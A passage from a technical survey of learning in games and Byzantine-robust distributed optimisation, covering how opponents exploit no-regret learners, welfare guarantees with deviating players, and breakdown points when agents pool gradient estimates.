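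The learner earns a total of zero, which is the most any single action would have earned, so it has no regret. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) uses this game to argue that an algorithm can be exploitable and still have no regret. The learner does no worse than it would against the row player's best fixed mixture.

### Defences and their limits

Swap regret, a stricter measure, does detect the problem. For each action, it compares what the learner earned in the rounds when it played that action with what each alternative would have earned in those rounds. Middle would have earned 450 more than Right over the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right. A learner with low swap regret would have moved to Middle soon after trying Right, and the row player's plan would have failed.

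Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret tends to zero, no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Even a strategic opponent therefore can't do better than by playing one fixed mixed strategy. The guarantee can take a long time to become useful, as Hartline illustrates with a game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

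The Stackelberg value is zero, because the learner prefers Right whenever the row player might play Up. But this preference is slight. If the row player always plays Up and the learner chooses Left in half of the rounds, the learner's average regret is only 0.005, and the row player earns 0.5 a round.

Low swap regret is also not enough in games with several moves or private information. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines a stronger measure, profile swap regret, for a broad class of games and proves that an opponent gains nothing by varying its strategy exactly when this measure tends to zero. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) extends the Stackelberg benchmark to players with limited budgets.

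An opponent who knows the payoffs can quickly calculate the best fixed commitment, but finding the best sequence of changing actions may be impractical. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a near-optimal sequence against a standard weighting algorithm in every game. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend this to mean-based learners in general, and to opponents who may randomise in every round. These results concern the hardest games, and some plans, such as playing Top and then Bottom, are easy to find. The problem is also easy in zero-sum games, but there the opponent can gain no more than the learner's total regret.

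An opponent who does not know the learner's payoffs has to discover them during play. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that this is possible against any no-regret learner but may take exponentially many rounds. In one of its examples, finding the best commitment takes exponentially long against some mean-based learners but only a moderate number of rounds against any learner with low swap regret. Low swap regret, which stops an opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value, can thus make that value easier to reach. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites results in which an opponent cannot even approximate the value because the learner is noisy or is itself strategic.

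The two-player results are not guaranteed to hold for either side when there is more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a player facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value. The player can secure only a version of that value that allows the learners' actions to be correlated.

The learners lose some protection as well. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace where sellers use learning algorithms to set prices and the marketplace's owner looks for ways to profit from how those algorithms learn. Even if each seller's swap regret tends to zero, the owner may earn more by varying its strategy than by keeping it fixed.

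Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this without any knowledge of the owner's aims. The sellers must all use these algorithms, know one another's payoffs, and compute an equilibrium of the game among themselves in every round. No efficient algorithm is known for computing such equilibria in general. Collina and colleagues prove that any efficient method that both protects the sellers and keeps their regret low would also provide an efficient way to compute these equilibria.

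## What no-regret learners secure as a group

A learner with low regret does nearly as well as its best single action would have done, whatever the other agents do. If every agent has low regret, their joint play also satisfies conditions that imply several guarantees about the group. Some of these guarantees depend only on the learners' conditions, so they hold however many deviators are present.

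### What joint play approaches

When all the players in a game use no-regret algorithms, the distribution of the action combinations they play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* points out that this condition matches regret exactly. If no player's average regret exceeds 0.01, no player could have gained more than 0.01 a round by sticking to one action against what the others played.

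Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always match each other's action and play each action a third of the time. Both earn 0 on average, and either would also have earned 0 by always playing one action, such as rock, so the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet in every round, either player could have won by choosing a different action. A correlated equilibrium excludes such records because it also requires that no player could gain by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs. Learners approach a correlated equilibrium if their swap regret tends to zero.

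In two-player zero-sum games, low regret makes each player's average strategy approach a Nash equilibrium strategy, as in the example, where both players use each action equally often. In other games, the average strategies need not be close to any Nash equilibrium.

When some agents do not minimise regret, the record of play still satisfies the learners' no-regret conditions but may violate the other agents'. In the payoff table with Up and Down, if the row player always plays Up, the record is almost entirely (Up, Right). The column player could not have gained by switching actions, but the row player could have gained 1 a round by playing Down. A result about the group is therefore guaranteed to hold only if it relies on the learners' regret alone.

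### What low regret does for welfare

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the payoff table, the best total is 5 and the only equilibrium yields 3, so the price of anarchy is 5/3. When players minimise costs instead, the ratio is inverted so that it is always at least 1.

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues assumed that players have low regret, rather than that they reach equilibrium, in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). Their price of total anarchy is the ratio of the best possible welfare to the lowest average welfare that can result when all players minimise regret. It is never below the price of anarchy, because players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret. In the payoff table the two prices are equal, because a row player with low regret rarely plays Up.

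The worst-case bounds for no-regret learners and Nash equilibria are also equal when drivers choose routes through a network in which the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. Blum and colleagues show that the average total delay is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total. More generally, *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that in a wide class of games called smooth games, the sum of the players' regrets limits how far average costs can exceed the price-of-anarchy bound.

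With linear delays, a short calculation gives the exact form. Suppose *x* drivers use a road that *y* drivers would use in the best plan. For whole numbers, *y*(*x* + 1) is never more than (5*y*² + *x*²)/3. Adding this up over all roads shows that if each driver's delay were what they would get by switching alone to their route in the best plan, the total would be at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of the actual total. The drivers' actual delays exceed this sum by no more than their regrets, so the average total delay is at most

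2.5 × (lowest possible total) + 1.5 × (sum of all drivers' average regrets).

This formula still applies if one driver never learns. Suppose the lowest possible total is 1,000 minutes, the learners' regret has vanished, and one fixed driver could save 10 minutes a day by always taking another route. The bound rises from 2,500 to 2,515 minutes because the fixed driver adds only 1.5 times those 10 minutes, however much they delay everyone else. But many fixed drivers with large losses would make the bound useless.

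### A minimum for each seller

In some games, learners can guarantee themselves a minimum average payoff by minimising their own regret, even if other players do not. Blum and colleagues imagine *k* souvenir sellers in Paris who choose a location each day. Each of *n* tourists buys from the first stand they come to, and sellers at the same spot share their customers equally. A seller who minimises regret averages at least *n*/(2*k* − 2) sales in the long run, whatever the other sellers do. With ten sellers and 900 tourists, the guarantee is 50 sales, compared with an equal share of 90.

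The proof is easy if the rivals never move. Without the learner, the nine rivals would average 100 sales each. If the learner set up at the location of a randomly chosen rival, it would take at least half of that rival's sales, or at least 50 on average. At least one rival's location must therefore give it 50 or more sales, and a learner with low regret sells nearly as much as it would have there.

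If the rivals move, a location copied from Monday may be poor on Tuesday. Blum and colleagues therefore imagine Monday's nine rivals and Tuesday's nine rivals competing at once. The learner replaces one of these 18 at random, at the same location, and expects 900/18 = 50 sales.

Suppose the learner has replaced one of Monday's rivals. Removing the other eight Monday rivals cannot reduce its sales, and leaves it at one of Monday's locations facing Tuesday's nine rivals. Likewise, if it has replaced a Tuesday rival, removing the other eight leaves it at one of Tuesday's locations facing Monday's nine. The learner would therefore earn at least 50 on average by using Monday's locations on Tuesday and Tuesday's on Monday. The same holds for every pair of days, so if the learner had drawn a location at random from the rivals' whole record and kept it throughout, it would have earned at least 50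 on average. At least one fixed location would therefore have averaged 50 or more.

All nine rivals could be fixed players or adversaries. Fixed players can even limit the learner to exactly 50 customers. If the tourists are spread evenly over nine separate towns and each rival always stays in its own town, the learner has to share 100 customers with one rival whichever town it chooses.

The proof needs only three properties: total sales are constant, all sellers have the same options and are treated alike, and removing a seller never reduces another's sales. The last property could fail if tourists always bought from the second-nearest stand, because removing a seller might make another one the nearest and so reduce its sales.

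The sellers can all have low regret even if their choices never converge. Suppose there are nine towns with 100 tourists each and a tenth location with one tourist. If ten sellers rotate through the ten locations, each averages 90.1 sales. A seller who stayed in one town would usually share its tourists with another seller and would average only 55 sales, so nobody has any regret. But each day, the seller at the tenth location could do better by moving to a town, so the sellers are never at a Nash equilibrium.

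### Any number of deviators in a valid game

The location game protects each learner's own payoff. In valid games, low regret also protects the welfare of the whole group. The result for deviators requires four conditions:

- An additional action never reduces welfare.
- An action adds less to welfare the more the other players are already doing.
- Each player receives at least as much as its participation adds to welfare.
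- The players' payoffs add up to no more than total welfare.

One example is a market for internet access. Providers choose which places to serve, and those in the same place split its inhabitants equally. A provider's payoff is its number of customers, and welfare is the number of people with access. Suppose ten providers can each serve one place, and there is a city of 10,000 people and 209 towns of 1,000 each. Welfare is highest when they serve the city and nine towns, which gives 19,000 people access. If all ten serve the city, each has 1,000 customers and none would gain by moving to a town, but only 10,000 people have access.

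Blum and colleagues prove that if *k* learners minimise regret and any number of Byzantine players join them, average welfare is at least half the best welfare the *k* learners could reach alone. In the example, at least 9,500 people have access on average once regret has vanished.

Let OPT be the best welfare the learners could reach alone, and let their best plan be the actions that achieve it. The proof has five steps:

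1. Take any round and suppose that the learners carried out their best plan in addition to everything that all players actually did. Welfare would be at least OPT, because additional actions never reduce it.
2. Add the learners' parts of the plan to actual play one at a time. Each part adds no more than it would have added if that learner had played it instead of its actual action, because there is then less activity for it to overlap with. OPT is therefore at most actual welfare plus the sum of these contributions.
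3. If a learner had switched to its part of the plan, its payoff would have been at least its contribution. So OPT is at most actual welfare plus the payoffs the learners would have received by switching one at a time.
4. Average over all rounds. Each learner's part of the plan is a single fixed action, so it would have earned at most the learner's actual average payoff plus its average regret.
5. The learners' actual payoffs add up to no more than welfare. All players' payoffs together add up to no more than welfare, and the deviators' payoffs cannot be negative, because their participation never reduces it.

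If *W* is average welfare and *R* is the sum of the learners' average regrets, these steps give OPT ≤ 2*W* + *R*, or

*W* ≥ (OPT − *R*)/2.

The proof makes no assumption about how many deviators there are or how they choose their actions. They may change their behaviour every round, and their regret does not appear in the formula. The proof also requires no Lipschitz constant or error budget.

However, OPT is the most the learners could achieve without the deviators, which can be far less than everyone could achieve together. Suppose 200 fixed providers, 95 percent of the new total, join the ten learners and always serve the city. The learners do best by each serving a different town, which gives about 20,000 people access. This is more than the 19,000 the learners could have served alone, but less than a tenth of the 219,000 that all 210 providers could have served by spreading out. No guarantee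 could prevent this, since the learners cannot change where the fixed providers go.

Welfare still depends on which rule the learners follow. Blum and colleagues cite a valid game by Goemans and colleagues in which players always move to their current best reply, and welfare can fall to 1/n of the best possible, where n is the number of players. As n grows, each player's average payoff tends to zero, although each could guarantee itself 1 in every round. Players who minimised regret would each average at least about 1 in the long run.

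Private information can also weaken the guarantee. *The power of mediators* (2025) studies valid games in which players have private types, and compares the players' welfare with what they could achieve if their actions could depend on everyone's types. For one broad kind of coarse correlated equilibrium, players are guaranteed about 32 percent of that benchmark when types are independent. When types are correlated, the guaranteed share can shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of players *n* grows, even at an equilibrium without deviators.

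### When low regret is not enough

Blum and colleagues note that in some games Byzantine players can make both welfare and the learners' own payoffs arbitrarily bad. Suppose each worker in an office earns 1 a day unless somebody sets off the fire alarm, in which case nobody earns anything. If one fixed player sets it off every day, the learners earn nothing but have no regret, because no other action would have earned them more. This is not a valid game, since setting off the alarm reduces welfare.

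Additional drivers can likewise slow everyone down. Researchers measure such damage with the price of malice, which *SoK* (2019) describes as comparing the worst equilibrium with malicious players to the worst one among purely selfish players. The damage can be negative, meaning the other players end up better off. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, describes a "windfall of malice", in which the equilibrium improves for the other drivers after a malicious player takes control of part of the traffic. *SoK* gives a similar example from vaccination, where people who will never get vaccinated give everyone else a stronger reason to get vaccinated.

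Low regret can also be a poor guarantee when every player learns, if welfare depends on something the players do not care about. Blum and colleagues consider *n* players who each place one job of equal size on one of *n* identical machines. Each player wants a machine with a low load, but the designer wants to limit the load on the busiest machine, which is lowest when each machine runs one job.

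With 10,000 jobs, 200 groups of 50 can take turns crowding onto the first machine while every other job has a machine to itself. Each job faces an average load of about 1.25. It would have faced an average load of nearly 2 or more by staying on any one machine, so it has no regret. Yet the busiest machine runs 50 jobs in every round. The price of total anarchy in this game grows at least in proportion to √*n*, much faster than the price of anarchy.

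A good bound on total welfare does not by itself protect individuals. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that in simple load-balancing games, some outcomes that satisfy a standard welfare condition leave every agent far worse off than it could guarantee itself. Agents with low regret cannot reach such outcomes, because they earn nearly as much as the best fixed action in hindsight, which earns at least what they could have guaranteed themselves.

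### Learners with another aim count as Byzantine

A learner with an unanticipated utility function may have no regret under that function but high regret under the designer's. Suppose one of the ten internet providers wants to serve the town with the best scenery, even if several others are already there. It learns to choose that town every time, but the designer's utility function counts customers, and the provider could have had hundreds more elsewhere. Step 4 of the proof fails for this provider because it may earn much less than it would have by playing its part in the best plan.

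The designer can still count a provider with another aim among the Byzantine players. The benchmark then becomes the 18,000 that the other nine providers could reach alone, and the guarantee falls from 9,500 to 9,000. Each further provider with another aim lowers the guarantee by 500, until it is 5,000 with one ordinary learner left, and there is no guarantee if none remains.

Small differences in aims have a smaller effect. If a learner is wrong by at most δ about what each action pays, its average regret is at most 2δ higher on the designer's measure than on its own, because the error can make its actual choices look better by δ and the best alternative look worse by δ. Tsuchiya and colleagues use the same relation, added up over all rounds, for players who observe wrong payoffs. If all ten providers misjudge every place by up to 50 customers, *R* is at most 1,000 and average welfare is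 at least 9,000, so ten slightly mistaken learners reduce the guarantee as much as one with an entirely different aim.

A similar argument works for auctions. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) takes bidders who are at equilibrium for the actual distribution of their values and evaluates their strategies under a nearby distribution in which the values are independent. The bidders have only small regret under this nearby distribution. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of bidders with independent values, welfare is at most slightly below a known guarantee when regret is small enough. It then extends this result to the actual distribution.

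### Faster learning when everyone complies

Against arbitrary opponents, a learner's total regret over *T* rounds may have to grow in proportion to √*T*. If all players use suitable algorithms, their regret can grow much more slowly, because learners who change their strategies gradually are predictable.

Optimistic Hedge is a version of the weighting algorithm that Blum and Mansour describe. It counts the latest round twice, in effect predicting that the next round will resemble it. A player's regret is bounded by a term that grows with the errors in these predictions, minus a term that grows with how much the player's own strategy changes. The predictions are wrong only when the other players change their strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, adding the two players' regret bounds therefore cancels most of the prediction errors against the strategy-change terms, and each player's total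 regret stays below a constant. Their average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/*T* rather than 1/√*T*.

Extending this result to all finite games took much longer. The best bound on each player's total regret fell from √*T* to *T*^(1/4) in 2015, to a power of log *T* in 2021, and to log *T* in 2022. In August and September 2026, several papers removed the dependence on *T*. The algorithms in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) and in Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos's *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) predict the next payoffs from many earlier rounds, while the one in *Multiplicative Optimism* needs only the latest round. Ha's *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) proves that even plain Optimistic Hedge keeps regret below a constant, but does not show how large that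 constant is.

The size of the constant matters in practice. Suppose ten players have two actions each and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The bound of Abbadi and colleagues limits each player's total regret to about 580,000, which is lower than an ordinary no-regret guarantee of 2√(*T* ln 2) only after about 120 billion rounds. The bound in *Multiplicative Optimism* is about 820, which is lower than the ordinary guarantee after about 240,000 rounds.

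All these results assume that every player follows the rule and, after each round, learns the expected payoff of each of its actions against the others' mixed strategies. Abbadi and colleagues note that constant regret is impossible without this feedback, except in very special cases. A stage learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, so it could not use these methods.

### What deviation does to the speed

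Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that if an opponent stops following the algorithm, a player who continues with the fast version, Optimistic Hedge at a constant learning rate, may suffer regret that grows in proportion to *T*. An earlier remedy was to monitor how much payoffs vary and switch to a slower, safer algorithm once the variation passes a threshold. But an opponent who strays briefly and then returns to the algorithm can leave the learner with the slower guarantee for the rest of the game.

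Tsuchiya and colleagues instead let the learning rate adapt to what the player observes. A player's deviation in a round is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the algorithm recommends and those the player uses. If the algorithm recommends rock and the player chooses paper, the deviation is 2, the largest possible.

Let *C*₁ be a player's own total deviation, *C*₂ the opponent's, and *m* the number of actions each has. In a two-player zero-sum game, and ignoring constant factors, the player's total regret is at most

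√((log *m* + *C*₁ + *C*₂) log *m*) + *C*₁.

It is also at most √(*T* log *m*) + *C*₁, so the opponent can never raise the bound above the usual worst case. The player does not need to know either total in advance. The next table applies these bounds to a game of a million rounds in which the player always complies. The figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are only orders of magnitude.

| Rounds in which the opponent deviates completely | Opponent's total deviation | Bound on the player's total regret | Bound on the distance of average play from equilibrium |
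|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 200 | 14 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 140 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | No useful bound |

Tsuchiya and colleagues prove matching lower bounds. In general, no algorithm can prevent a player's regret from growing with the square root of the opponent's deviation and in proportion to the player's own deviation. Players therefore have a reason to follow the algorithm, since their own deviation can increase their regret much more than an equal amount of deviation by the opponent.

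A permanently fixed player can deviate from the algorithm in every round. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the fixed player chooses rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Once the learner has settled on paper, the algorithm would recommend scissors to the fixed player. The fixed player's probabilities differ from this recommendation by 0.5 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.75 for scissors, a total of 1.5 per round. After 10,000 rounds the total is about 15,000 and still growing, so the bound based on deviation returns to the √*T* worst case.

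But the same theorem contains another bound, which depends on how much the learner's expected payoffs change between rounds. This is measured by squaring the largest change in any action's expected payoff in each round and adding up the squares. Against one fixed mixed strategy these expected payoffs never change, so the learner's regret stays below a constant even when that strategy is far from what the algorithm recommends.

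This advantage depends on seeing expected payoffs. The fixed player's actual choices change between consecutive rounds 62.5 percent of the time. For a learner who sees only those choices, each change alters some action's payoff by 2 (4 when squared), so the measured variation grows by 2.5 per round on average and the bound again grows with √*T*. Actual regret may be much lower than this bound, as it is for fictitious play against this fixed player.

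Neither bound guarantees that the fixed player's strategy is good. The fixed player loses 0.25 a round to paper but could win 1 a round by playing scissors, so the average strategies stay 1.25 away from equilibrium however fast the learner learns.

With more than two players, Tsuchiya and colleagues bound each player's swap regret. Ignoring its dependence on the numbers of players and actions, the bound is log *T* + min{√(*S* log *T*), √(*T* log *T*)} + *C*, where *S* is the total deviation of all players and *C* is the player's own. The bound depends on total deviation rather than the fraction of players who deviate. One fixed player among a thousand can increase *S* by up to 2 every round, which is enough to return everyone's guarantee to roughly √*T*. An error budget might easily cover that player, and the learners' average regret still tends to zero, but it is no longer guaranteed to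 do so quickly.

*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) extends this robustness to players who do not know how large the payoffs can be. Its method for two-player zero-sum games keeps the square-root dependence on the opponent's deviation, but its method for many players does not. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* obtains a guarantee close to the original one for a certain class of games, provided each player's total deviation stays below a fixed level. A player who deviates by the same amount in every round eventually exceeds any such level.

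## Mistaken objectives when agents pool their estimates

In machine learning and control engineering, decentralised learning often means that agents pool what they know to find one answer for everybody. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, give the example of agents who must agree on a place to meet. Each agent has a cost function for travelling to each location, and the group wants the location with the lowest total cost. Hospitals that train a model together choose the model's settings instead of a location, and each hospital's cost is the model's error on that hospital's data.

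The agents usually keep their data private. They send each other either their current estimate of the best answer or a gradient, the slope of their cost function at a proposed answer. A gradient shows which way to move the answer to lower that agent's cost, and how quickly the cost would fall.

### One agent that never updates

Suppose three agents start with the numbers 0, 6 and 12, and in every round each replaces its number with the average of all three. If they all do this, they agree on 6 after one round. If the third agent never changes its number, the other two still move to 6 in the first round, but then to 8, 9.3 and 10.2. Each later round closes a third of their remaining gap to 12, so they are at 11.8 after ten rounds and continue to approach 12.

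Adding more agents only delays this. If 999 agents average their numbers with one that always stays at 12, each round closes a thousandth of the remaining gap. Closing half of the gap takes about 700 rounds, but all the agents still end up at 12. In the three-action game, by contrast, one fixed player among a thousand would use up a tiny part of the error budget.

The agents' own data do not stop them from being drawn towards the third agent's fixed value of 12 either. In the standard method, each agent averages its neighbours' estimates with its own and then takes a small step that lowers its own cost. Suppose the first two agents would prefer 0 and 6, so their best compromise is 3. If each moves a tenth of the way to its preferred number after averaging, their estimates settle around 9.75; if each moves a hundredth of the way, they settle around 11.7. The method normally shrinks the steps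 towards zero so that the agents can agree exactly, but this also removes the pull away from 12. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that a single agent with a constant value draws all the others to it in any network where its value can reach them, directly or through other agents.

### Discarding extreme values

The usual defence is to discard the most extreme numbers before averaging. If at most *t* agents may be faulty, a trimmed mean drops the *t* highest and *t* lowest and averages the rest. Suppose four honest agents report 10, 11, 12 and 13, with a mean of 11.5, and a fifth agent may report anything.

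| Number from the fifth agent | Mean of all five | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −10.8 | 11 |
| 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 12 |
| 100 | 29.2 | 12 |

The fifth agent can move the trimmed mean only between 11 and 12. If its number is the highest or lowest, the rule discards it. Otherwise, both discarded numbers come from honest agents, and the fifth agent's number lies between them.

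Sundaram and Gharesifard adapt this to networks in which agents hear only from their neighbours. Each agent discards up to *t* of the highest values above its own and up to *t* of the lowest below it. If the network is well enough connected, the honest agents come to agree on an estimate between the lowest and highest of their individually preferred values. This can require many connections. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that earlier robust methods for sparse networks needed a network that stays connected unless at least 2*t* agents are removed. With 50 adversaries, every agent would therefore need at least 100 neighbours.

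The guarantee also allows a range of outcomes. In one of Sundaram and Gharesifard's examples, three honest agents prefer 0 and a fourth prefers 9, with costs equal to the squared distance, so the honest optimum is 2.25. A fifth agent first copies the majority. The three then discard the fourth agent's estimate as the most extreme, and the group drifts towards 0. Next, the fifth agent moves its estimate above the fourth's, so the others discard the fifth agent's estimate and use the fourth's again. By repeating this, the fifth agent keeps the group moving between two values forever. If it stayed at 0 instead, the group would settle at 0 rather than 2.25.

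Discarding values can move the result away from the optimum even when every agent is honest. Suppose 300 agents prefer 0 and 100 prefer 8, and nobody has more than one neighbour from the smaller group. The optimum is 2. But a method that has to withstand one adversary in every neighbourhood must allow for all 100 being adversaries who really prefer 0. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that any method guaranteed to stay within the honest agents' range must then return 0.

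### Faithful agents with the wrong cost function

An agent may follow the protocol but have the wrong cost function, for example because its sensor is miscalibrated or its data is mislabelled. Such an agent resembles a learner with an unanticipated utility function, except that other agents rely on what it reports. They cannot recognise it, because an honest agent with unusual data would send the same messages. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) likewise notes that Byzantine agents cannot be told apart from honest agents whose losses are outliers.

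An agent that follows the protocol with a mistaken objective has less influence than one that never updates. Suppose faulty data make the fifth agent prefer 20, while the four honest agents prefer 10, 11, 12 and 13. If all five follow the protocol and their costs are squared distances, they settle on 13.2. If the fifth agent never moved from 20, the other four would end up there too.

Even so, nothing limits how wrong a cost function can be. An agent that wanted the group to choose 20 could follow the protocol as if it preferred 54, which would make the average of the five preferences 20. Sundaram and Gharesifard generalise this to any algorithm that always finds the optimum when every agent is honest. If the honest agents' cost functions can vary enough, a single agent can steer such an algorithm to any value without being detected.

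Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, asked whether a more careful algorithm could minimise the average cost of the honest agents alone. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) explains why the goal leaves out the faulty agents' true costs: the others may never learn anything about them. Su and Vaidya proved that even this reduced goal is impossible in general. Their proof works with four agents, of whom at most one is faulty, and these cost functions:

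- agent 1: (*x* + 1)²
- agents 2 and 3: *x*², apart from a constant that makes no difference
- agent 4: (*x* − 1)²

The honest optimum is −1/3 if agent 4 has the wrong cost function and +1/3 if agent 1 does. Agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case. The impossibility does not depend on malice, because neither faulty agent lies about the cost function it holds or breaks the protocol.

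Su and Vaidya then settled for minimising a weighted average of the honest costs, in which some honest agents may have no weight. With ten agents, three of them faulty, no algorithm can guarantee a non-zero weight to more than four of the seven honest agents. One of their algorithms guarantees at least four, each with a weight of one eighth or more. In each round it discards the three largest and three smallest gradients, then updates the estimate using the midpoint between the largest and smallest that remain. The other three honest agents may be ignored because their preferences are indistinguishable from the faulty agents' reports.

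### When the honest optimum can still be found

The impossibility no longer holds if the honest agents' costs are redundant enough. Suppose six coastal stations each measure the direction of a ship, and up to two of them are faulty. Each accurate bearing gives a line on the map that passes through the ship, and a station's cost is the squared distance between the estimated position and its line. If no two of the true lines coincide, any two honest stations are enough to locate the ship.

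The stations can look for a point where four lines meet. The four honest lines meet at the ship. Any other four lines include at least two honest ones, which cross only at the ship, so four lines cannot meet anywhere else. With five stations, this no longer works, because two faulty stations can report lines that cross on an honest station's line. Three lines then meet at the wrong point, while the three honest lines meet at the ship.

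Gupta and Vaidya call the necessary property 2*t*-redundancy. It requires that the true cost functions of any *n* − 2*t* of the *n* agents have a common minimum, and that this minimum is the same whichever agents one picks. With six stations and *t* = 2, the condition applies to every pair of stations. Gupta and Vaidya prove that, for smooth, bowl-shaped (convex) costs, an algorithm can find the exact honest optimum if and only if the agents have this property. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) applies the same condition to agents that communicate without a central server, and gives an algorithm that succeeds under some further assumptions about their costs.

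Agents with different objectives do not have this redundancy. For them, Gupta and Vaidya give a weaker guarantee, which holds if costs are never negative and fewer than half of the agents are faulty. Their algorithm finds an answer at which the total cost to all but at most *t* of the honest agents is no higher than the minimum total cost to all the honest agents, though the agents left out may have far higher costs.

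### How much honest agents may differ

Most real data lie between complete redundancy and complete independence. Hospitals with different patients would train somewhat different models on their own, but their data still have much in common. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure such differences with two numbers, *G* and *B*. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of honest agent *i*, and let *g* be the average of all the honest gradients. For every possible answer, they require that

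average of ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*²‖*g*‖²,

where the bars denote length. At the honest optimum *g* is zero, so *G* limits how strongly the agents disagree there. *B* limits how fast their disagreement can grow as the answer moves away from the optimum. If the costs are squared distances from different preferred values, the disagreement is the same everywhere and *B* can be zero.

Most earlier work on faulty agents assumed that *B* was zero, but Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even in a simple regression with two agents. One agent's data give a gradient equal to the parameter being estimated, θ, while the other's data contain no information about θ and give a gradient of zero. The average gradient is θ/2, and each agent's gradient differs from it by θ/2, so *B* = 1. This difference grows without limit as θ does, so no value of *G* alone could bound it.

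Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any level of accuracy unless

*t*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²).

This limit is the breakdown point. Fewer than half of the agents may be faulty if *B* = 0, and fewer than a third if *B* = 1. The regression example shows why. Suppose a third of all agents are faulty, and half of the honest ones have data that carry no information about θ. There are then as many faulty agents as informed honest ones. If the two groups keep reporting different values, nobody can tell which group is honest, because the uninformed agents have no data that would favour either value.

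The proof uses nearly the same arrangement. One group of *t* agents prefers one answer, another group of *t* prefers a different one, and the rest care very little. Either of the first two groups could be the faulty one. If *t*/*n* reaches the breakdown point, the two preferred answers can be arbitrarily far apart without violating the condition on *G* and *B*.

Below the breakdown point, an error remains however long the agents train. The average honest cost may exceed its minimum by at least

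(*G*²/8μ) × *t*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*t*),

where μ measures how sharply that cost curves upwards. Twice as much disagreement at the optimum therefore means four times as much error. The table gives the second factor for populations in which only some honest agents have informative data. In the regression example, *B*² is the number of uninformed honest agents divided by the number of informed ones.

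| Honest agents with informative data | *B*² | Breakdown point | Error factor with 5% faulty | Error factor with 9% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Half | 1 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| A quarter | 3 | 20% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| A tenth | 9 | 9.1% | 0.11 | 9.0 |

Allouah and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest agents, each with images of only one digit. All four robust methods they tried failed once more than a quarter of all agents were faulty. The older theory, which put the limit at one half, could not explain this.

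### Sampling noise and fixed disagreement

Agents usually estimate their gradients from small random samples of their data, which makes honest agents' estimates differ even more. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) quantifies this effect. It describes each rule for combining gradients by a robustness coefficient κ, such that the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest mean is at most κ times the variance of the honest values. No rule can have a κ below *t*/(*n* − 2*t*).

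If σ² is the variance of the sampling noise, two errors remain after long training. Ignoring constant factors, they are

κσ²/(1 − κ*B*²) and κ*G*²/(1 − κ*B*²).

The first disappears if each agent sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum) instead of the latest one. Ruan and colleagues prove that no choice of step size or momentum removes the second in the worst case. Similarly, in games, longer sampling reduces stage learners' own mistakes but not the share of fixed players.

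With the smallest possible κ, the condition κ*B*² < 1 gives exactly the breakdown point of Allouah and colleagues. In 2023 they knew of no rule that reached this κ, although several came within a constant factor of it. Practical methods may therefore break down earlier than the theory requires.

### Wrong data do less harm than arbitrary messages

Su and Vaidya's proof needs only faithful agents with wrong cost functions. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) shows that such agents and Byzantine agents differ in how they affect the trained model's performance on new data. Earlier work had found similar guarantees for both for error on the training data.

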